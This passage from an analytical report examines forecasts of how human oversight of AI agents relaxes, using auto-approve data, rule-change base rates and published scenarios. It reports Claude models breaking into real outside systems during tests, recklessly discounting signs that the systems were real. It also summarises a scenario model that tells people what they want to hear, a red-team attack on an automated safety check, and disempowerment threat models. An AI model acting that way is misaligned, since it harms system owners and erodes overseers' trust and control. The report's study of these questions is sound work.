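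AI companies also had failures in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

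In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

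The timing suggests that the incidents contributed but does not prove it, because heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown that autumn. It is clearer that the evaluators do a different job from the one users have been giving up. Six people cannot approve every agent's actions, but they can examine whether the company's automated checks work, read internal evidence that outsiders never see and tell the public if they disagree with the company's account. Oversight norms are therefore loosening for individual actions and tightening for the companies that build the systems, much as trading firms stopped approving orders but had to follow rules about their limits.

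The two changes may not balance each other. Anthropic's new default affects a very large number of sessions every day, while the evaluators can look closely at only a few questions at a time. Their access also depends on agreements with the companies rather than on a legal duty, so it could shrink without a vote in any parliament. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law require evaluators inside the leading AI companies. A legal requirement would be harder to drop once the incidents are out of the news, although the EU's delay shows that lawmakers can postpone oversight duties too.

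## Turning measured drift into forecasts of relaxed oversight

A forecast of when people will relax their oversight of AI has to start from the speeds researchers have measured so far. The table gives one speed for each field.

| Field | Measure | Start | End | Time or tenure | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security warnings | Dangerous phone apps rejected | 87% | 55% | 3 weeks | Good: field experiment by Vance and colleagues, though students risked nothing |
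| Driver assistance | Time distracted, Volvo group A | 5.7% | 18.8% | Weeks 1–2 to weeks 3–4 | Weak: Reagan and colleagues had ten drivers and under three hours of use |
| Coding agents | Sessions on auto-approve | about 20% | over 40% | 50 to 750 sessions | Fair: huge records from Anthropic, but different people at each end |
| Code review | Agents' pull requests approved | 30.1% | 36.8% | Earlier to later reviews, within 7 months | Fair: Yu and colleagues followed the same 400 people but could not measure code quality |
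| Chatbots | US adults more concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 52% | 2023 to 2026 | Good for opinion (Pew Research Center), none for checking |
| Robotaxis | San Francisco voters in favor | 44% | 67% | 22 months | Fair: two polls by GrowSF, which campaigns for the cars |
| Trading | Currency trading done by computers | 0% | about 36% | 2003 to 2007 | Good for use (Chaboud and colleagues), none for supervision |
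| Airliner cockpits | Crew on United's Boeing 737s | 3 | 2 | 14 years after approval for two | Exact dates, but one airline |

These speeds differ too much for an average to be meaningful. The log-odds of the students rejecting dangerous apps fell by 1.7 in three weeks. The log-odds of support for robotaxis in San Francisco rose by 0.95 in 22 months, a rate more than 50 times slower.

### Why habits, opinions and rules need separate forecasts

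People's oversight habits change as they use the automation more, so a forecast of those habits should be based on sessions or miles rather than months. It also has to account for the mix of new and experienced users, because the average across users can jump when fewer newcomers join, even if nobody's habits change any faster.

Opinions about automation change more with the date than with how long someone has used it, because news reaches new and experienced users at about the same time. They can also move in either direction. Concern about AI jumped 14 points around ChatGPT's release and then stayed level for three years, and fear of self-driving cars rose by three to ten points after the Uber crash. Without a way to predict the news, the safest forecast for an opinion series is usually its latest value with a wide margin of error.

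Rules tend to stay fixed for years and then change on a single day. A forecast about a rule should therefore give the probability that it changes by a given date.

Public opinion is a poor basis for forecasting oversight norms. Americans were as concerned about AI in June 2026 as they had been in 2023, so a forecaster who relied on opinion would have expected the norms to hold, but Anthropic changed Claude Code's default two months later.

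### Extrapolating a habit

Anthropic's auto-approve figures are the best basis for forecasting habits because they cover the widest range of experience. The share of sessions on auto-approve rises from about 20% at 50 sessions of experience to about 40% at 750, so the odds rise by about 29% with each doubling of experience. For the share to reach half, the odds have to rise from 0.67 to 1, a factor of 1.5. At the same rate, that takes 1.6 more doublings, or about 2,300 sessions in total. The table extends the same curve.

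| Share of sessions on auto-approve | Sessions of experience | Time at five sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,300 | 15 months |
| 60% | 7,000 | 4 years |
| 75% | 48,000 | 26 years |
| 90% | 990,000 | over 500 years |

The forecast assumes that today's beginners will eventually behave like today's veterans. That assumption would be wrong if cautious users tend to quit. The forecast also assumes that the product and its default stay the same, and that the odds keep rising by the same proportion with each doubling. Two points are not enough to test that last assumption, because many different curves pass through both.

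Small changes in the inputs shift the forecast a lot. Anthropic gives the later figure only as "over 40%". If it was 45%, users would reach 50% after about 1,200 sessions instead of 2,300. If the typical new user had completed 10 sessions rather than 50, they would reach it after about 4,500. A careful forecast therefore puts the 50% point between 1,000 and 5,000 sessions, or a year and a half to seven years for someone who opens the tool twice a day.

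The slow upper end of the curve is more informative than the halfway point. A habit that grows by a fixed proportion each time experience doubles eventually almost stops changing on a human time scale, so habit alone would leave many sessions under manual approval indefinitely. If nearly everyone stops approving actions, somebody has probably changed the default.

### Extrapolating a series that a new default interrupted

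In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permission rules for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. If that rate held, the share would reach 90% in about 40 weeks, in late March 2027.

A logistic curve, on which log-odds rise at a steady rate, slows down as fewer people are left to change. Its slope is k × p × (1 − p), where p is the current share and k is the weekly rise in log-odds. A rise of one percentage point a week at p = 0.495 gives k = 0.04. At that rate, the log-odds take about 55 weeks to rise from −0.02 to 2.20, and the share reaches 90% in early July 2027.

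Neither forecast will get a fair test, because auto mode became the default on August 14 and it suspends the broadest standing rules. Someone with such a rule still counts toward the 49.5%, but the commands it covers no longer run unchecked. New users also see far fewer of the prompts that led earlier users to write rules, so the share could level off or fall without anyone becoming more careful. Both curves predicted about 58% for August 14, so even perfect data up to that day could not have shown which was right.

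A forecaster could have anticipated the change from Anthropic's product releases. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March and opened it to all Claude Code users in July, five weeks before it became the default. A trial of a replacement is a better sign that a norm is about to change than a steady rise in private shortcuts.

Even then, the exact date is hard to predict. In August, Anthropic planned to extend the default to Enterprise customers "in the coming month". In late October, it still described the change as upcoming, at least for some of its apps.

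Trends can also end without any change in the rules. The longest runs of Claude Code nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and early January 2026, but became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays. A forecast based on the autumn trend would have predicted another doubling by spring.

A forecast for a series like this needs a curve that applies while the rules stay the same, plus a monthly probability that they change. If that probability is 5%, there is only about a 52% chance that the rules will stay the same for the 55 weeks the logistic curve takes to reach 90%.

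### A yearly chance that a rule changes

Any one rule changes rarely, so a forecast of when it will change has to come from comparable cases. The simplest method is to divide the number of rules that changed by the total number of years in which they could have changed. In the previous section's table, people lost five jobs to automation 55, 14, 21, 48 and 5 years after a machine first did the work. That is five changes in 143 years, or about 3.5% a year.

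That rate might suit a rule about trains or aircraft, but it would have been far too low for Claude Code, whose default changed less than five months after the automated check first appeared. The choice of comparable cases will usually affect the forecast more than any later adjustment.

The next step is to adjust the rate for features of the particular rule:

- Cost of supervision. Employers have more reason to drop a check that takes up many hours of paid work. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, expects AI agents to disrupt "approval-heavy, timing-sensitive workflows" first.
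- Speed of the system. People cannot approve each action if the system completes thousands in a second, as trading software does.
- Visibility of failure. A firm can more easily drop a check if the resulting errors take months to surface.
- Reversibility. Mistakes that someone can undo make lighter supervision more acceptable. Anthropic sampled almost a million actions by agents on its public interface and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, though those few may do most of the damage.
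- Liability. A firm that pays for failures may keep a person to prevent them or, as Elish's "moral crumple zone" suggests, to take the blame. If the law accepts an automated check as sufficient care, liability could instead speed up the change.

The cases in earlier sections support the direction of most of these adjustments, but they are too few to show how large each one should be.

An accident can also lead to a stricter rule. The expected number of such changes per year is the number of serious public failures per year times the chance that a failure leads to one. That chance is well below 100%, since Waymo kept running without safety drivers after the San Francisco blackout, although California had suspended Cruise's permits after its accident.

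All the numbers in this example are invented. An insurer requires an employee to approve every payment that an AI agent proposes. A forecaster finds comparable rules at other firms and counts eight relaxations over a combined 80 years, or 0.10 a year.

| Feature | At this insurer | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of supervision | Approvals occupy 60 employees | 1.5 |
| Speed | The agent takes seconds, and approval takes two days | 1.6 |
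| Visibility of failure | Overpayments surface only in audits | 1.25 |
| Reversibility | The insurer can recover some wrong payments | 1.0 |
| Liability | The insurer bears the losses and may face fines | 0.5 |

The multipliers come to 1.5 in total, so the rate of relaxation, r, is 0.15 a year. The forecaster expects one serious public failure every ten years and thinks half of such failures would lead to a stricter rule, so the rate of tightening, a, is 0.05. The chance that the insurer relaxes the rule within t years, before any accident tightens it, is

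r / (r + a) × (1 − e^(−(r + a) × t)).

Over five years, that gives a 47% chance that the rule is relaxed first, a 16% chance that it is tightened first, and a 37% chance that it doesn't change. If accidents were impossible, the chance of relaxation would be 53%.

The 47% is a rough estimate. With only eight events, the true base rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.20 a year, which puts the five-year chance of relaxation between 25% and 70% even if the multipliers are right. Some of the multipliers may also count the same thing twice, because a two-day delay is itself part of the burden of supervision.

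The model also simplifies by assuming a constant yearly rate. The chance of relaxation is probably close to zero until somebody has tested an alternative, and much higher afterwards. If the insurer began a trial in which employees watched payments go through without approving them, the forecaster should raise the rate at once.

### Writing a question that can be settled

Some published predictions about oversight are impossible to grade. Allwork.Space's *40% Of Agentic AI Projects Will Fail By 2027* (2025) reports Gartner's forecast that AI agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. Nobody counts day-to-day work decisions, so reasonable people could disagree in 2028 about whether the forecast came true.

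A forecasting question needs an indicator, a threshold, a date and a source so that people can settle it. The examples below cover an opinion, a rule and a habit.

| Question | Indicator | Threshold | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Americans become less worried about AI? | Share "more concerned than excited" | Below 45% | First survey of 2028 | Pew Research Center, with unchanged wording |
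| Will Europe let one pilot fly alone during cruise? | Rules for airline passenger flights | One pilot alone for over 60 minutes at a time | December 31, 2032 | EASA's published rules |
| Will a company's staff relax their approval of agents' actions without good reason? | Share of actions that a person checks, and serious errors missed per 1,000 actions | Checks fall by at least 20 points and missed errors do not fall | 2028 compared with 2027 | Outside audit with the same method in both years |

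The thresholds exclude changes that would mean little. Pew Research Center's figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, so a result below 45% would be well outside sampling error. European pilots may already take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes, so a 60-minute threshold keeps that practice from counting as a "yes".

The question about missed errors can help distinguish warranted relaxation from complacency. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 actions are faulty, and that staff check every action and catch half the faults, so five get through. A year later, staff check only 40% of actions and still catch half the faults among those. If better software has cut the faults to two per 1,000, then 1.6 get through, so staff do less checking and miss fewer errors. If the software has cut the faults only to eight, then 6.4 get through, so the relaxed checking has let through more errors than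 before.

The test is approximate. In the better case, full checking would have let through one error instead of 1.6, and the difference might matter if each error is very harmful. The count also provides little information about failures too rare to appear in an audit.

Audits would also have to be large. In a sample of 2,000 actions, auditors would expect to find 10 missed errors at a rate of five per 1,000 and about 13 at a rate of 6.4 per 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance. They would need to examine more than 20,000 actions each year to tell those rates apart. They could reduce the work by planting known errors to measure how many of them staff catch, and by estimating the fault rate separately.

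Question writers should also state what happens if the source disappears or changes its method. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 185 people answered *When will an AI program be better than humans*, a question about forecasting on the site itself, and their combined estimate was August 2032. Metaculus annulled the question, so nobody will learn how accurate those predictions were.

### Published forecasts of relaxed oversight

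*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasts that most people will at first be reluctant to let AI agents buy things without asking, but that automatic approval of small purchases will become normal over the next few years as the agents grow more reliable and earn trust. The forecast covers both habits and norms, and it resembles the Beta model, in which successes gradually raise trust.

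The June 2027 chapter of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* applies similar reasoning to larger decisions. Staff at a fictional AI company become less skeptical about deferring to their most advanced model as it builds a good record on short-term decisions. The model is less helpful with decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear. A good record on decisions with quick feedback is weak evidence about decisions without it, so staff who extended their trust from the first kind to the second would be complacent.

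In the same scenario, people need several days to check one day of the model's work by April 2027, and weaker AI systems do most of the monitoring. Something similar has already happened. In August 2026, software screened all of the more than one billion agent actions on Anthropic's main internal platform.

Other forecasts attribute relaxed oversight to competition rather than trust. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight will lose to those that hand substantial control to AI, because AI will make better and faster decisions. AI systems are also easier to copy than trained staff and face fewer regulations than human workers. People will have less reason to learn skills that AI is about to take over. If so, institutions would find it harder to restore human oversight after an accident, because fewer people could do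 the job.

Similarly, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that replacing human managers will come to seem inevitable because a company that refuses will fall behind, even though nobody sets out to give up authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) extends the argument to armed forces, whose leaders may consider not adopting faster systems irresponsible. But it also suggests an opposing pressure, since each country has reason to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

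Trading supports the argument that competition pushes firms to relax oversight, since firms negotiated over pre-trade checks that slowed them down. But the market access rule limited this pressure by imposing the same duty on every broker with direct access, so none could gain an advantage by dropping its checks. United kept paying for a third crew member on its 737s until 1981, even though some rivals flew jets with two. Competitive pressure alone is therefore not enough to predict when oversight will be relaxed, and Kulveit and colleagues do not give a date.

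*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which describes scenarios set around 2049, says that institutions may hand decisions to AI partly because it looks objective. People would then trust AI most where their oversight is weakest, in fields too complex for them to check.

At least one forecast points toward stricter formal oversight. Gartner (2026) predicted in March that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. It also predicted that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require explanations and a human in the loop for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. Both could come true if governments rely more on AI while tightening their formal rules, but the people in the loop might still not examine anything. Gartner did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at either percentage,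 and it sells advice to the organizations such predictions are about.

Experts were divided even before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* reports that, of 540 people who responded in the summer of 2022, 44% thought AI systems would be designed by 2035 to let humans easily control most decisions relevant to their lives, and 56% thought they would not. Paul Jones, a professor emeritus of information science, argued that people can override the defaults in search engines but almost never do. Marc Rotenberg, who heads an AI policy center, expected new laws within a decade to set high standards for human oversight and shut down systems that fell short. The EU has since passed such a law but postponed the law's oversight requirements.

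The respondents were not a random sample, so the 56% does not represent experts in general. The question would also be hard to settle in 2035, because it does not define "easily" or "most". And people may choose not to supervise a system they could easily control.

### How such forecasts have turned out

Some forecasts of single-pilot airline flights are old enough to check. *Jerome Bouchard and Nicolas Baggioni on Single Pilot Commercial Flights* (2017) said that passengers might see a single pilot in the cockpit within three to five years, and that the change was inevitable because airlines wanted to cut costs. Five years later, airliners still had two pilots. Fortune (2022) reported that EASA thought single-pilot flights could start in 2027, and that more than 40 countries had asked the United Nations' aviation body to help make them safe. In 2025, EASA concluded that manufacturers could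 not yet show that these flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots. A review by Harris suggests that single-pilot cargo flights may start in the early 2030s and passenger flights later that decade.

The expected date moved from about 2020–2022 to 2027 and then into the 2030s. Bouchard and Baggioni were right that airlines had a financial motive, but they seem to have inferred from it how soon the change would come. Metaculus forecasters were more cautious about a larger step. In the *Longbets series* (2020), they gave a 2.5% chance that passengers would routinely fly in planes with no pilot by 2030.

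Forecasts about AI have done better, at least over short periods. AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on measurable indicators had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. It judged that people were using agents more autonomously, as predicted, but it did not grade the forecast about small purchases. Claude Code's new default is broadly consistent with that forecast, though Anthropic justified the change by the quality of its automated check as well as by users' habits.

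The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, made 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, each only a year ahead. Slightly under half (33) were fully right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The hit rate depends on how bold the forecasts were, and they covered AI in general rather than oversight. Even so, this record is a reason to doubt any confident claim about what oversight will look like in 2030.

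### Objections to using past cases

The examples of automation in this field are mostly ones in which people eventually relaxed their oversight. Historians rarely write about the years in which a rule stayed the same, so a rate of relaxation based on famous cases will be too high.

The remedy is to include cases in which the person is still there. London's Victoria line, for example, has kept an operator on its automatic trains since 1968. Adding those 58 years without a change lowers the earlier rate from 3.5% to 2.5% a year, and counting the many other such cases would probably lower it further. But the records also leave out unnoticed changes, such as a firm quietly ending staff review of automated decisions, so the true rate for rules inside companies could be higher than the published cases suggest.

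Another objection is that AI improves much faster than elevators or autopilots did, so forecasts based on how quickly people relaxed their oversight of those technologies will be too slow. A two-week exercise provides some evidence for this. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's auto mode with simulated harmful actions, and Anthropic strengthened the automated check in response. The share the check missed fell from 12% to 7%, a faster improvement than human reviewers are likely to make.

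Models may also be capable of more independence than users give them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while 99.9% of Claude Code's runs ended within about 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that these figures measure different things, since the first is the difficulty of a task and the second is how long the agent ran. But if users have been giving models less independence than they can handle, they could relax their oversight quickly once they notice.

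Faster improvement shortens only the delays that unreliable technology causes. United's 737s were approved for a crew of two from the start, but contracts and arbitration delayed two-person crews for years. Rapid updates also make it harder to build a safety record. A company whose system takes a million actions a day could rule out failure rates above three in a million after one day without a failure, provided that it would have noticed any failure. But each new model would need a new record, and severe failures may take months to come to light. It makes sense to forecast much faster change in software defaults than the older cases suggest, but there is little reason yet to do so for laws or union contracts.

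Forecasts may also influence the norms they describe. If managers read that everyone will stop approving agents' actions by 2028, they may see less point in paying for reviewers. Forecasts that present relaxed oversight as inevitable also obscure the choice developers have. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent and need not treat autonomy as an inevitable result of greater capability.

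Measurements can have the same effect. When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it cited the growing share of users with standing permission rules, so evidence that habits had drifted became an argument for changing the norm. Its earlier research on experienced users had led it to advise against requiring people to approve every action. Both conclusions may be right, but they show that data on drift can affect the process forecasters are trying to predict.

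A forecast can also have the opposite effect, since a warning that reviewers are becoming careless might persuade a company to audit them. No study has measured which effect is stronger. Forecasters can reduce the problem by making conditional forecasts, such as a 50% chance that a firm drops its approval rule if nobody audits missed errors and a 20% chance if an outsider does. A manager or regulator could then compare the two numbers to see how much the forecaster expects an audit to matter.
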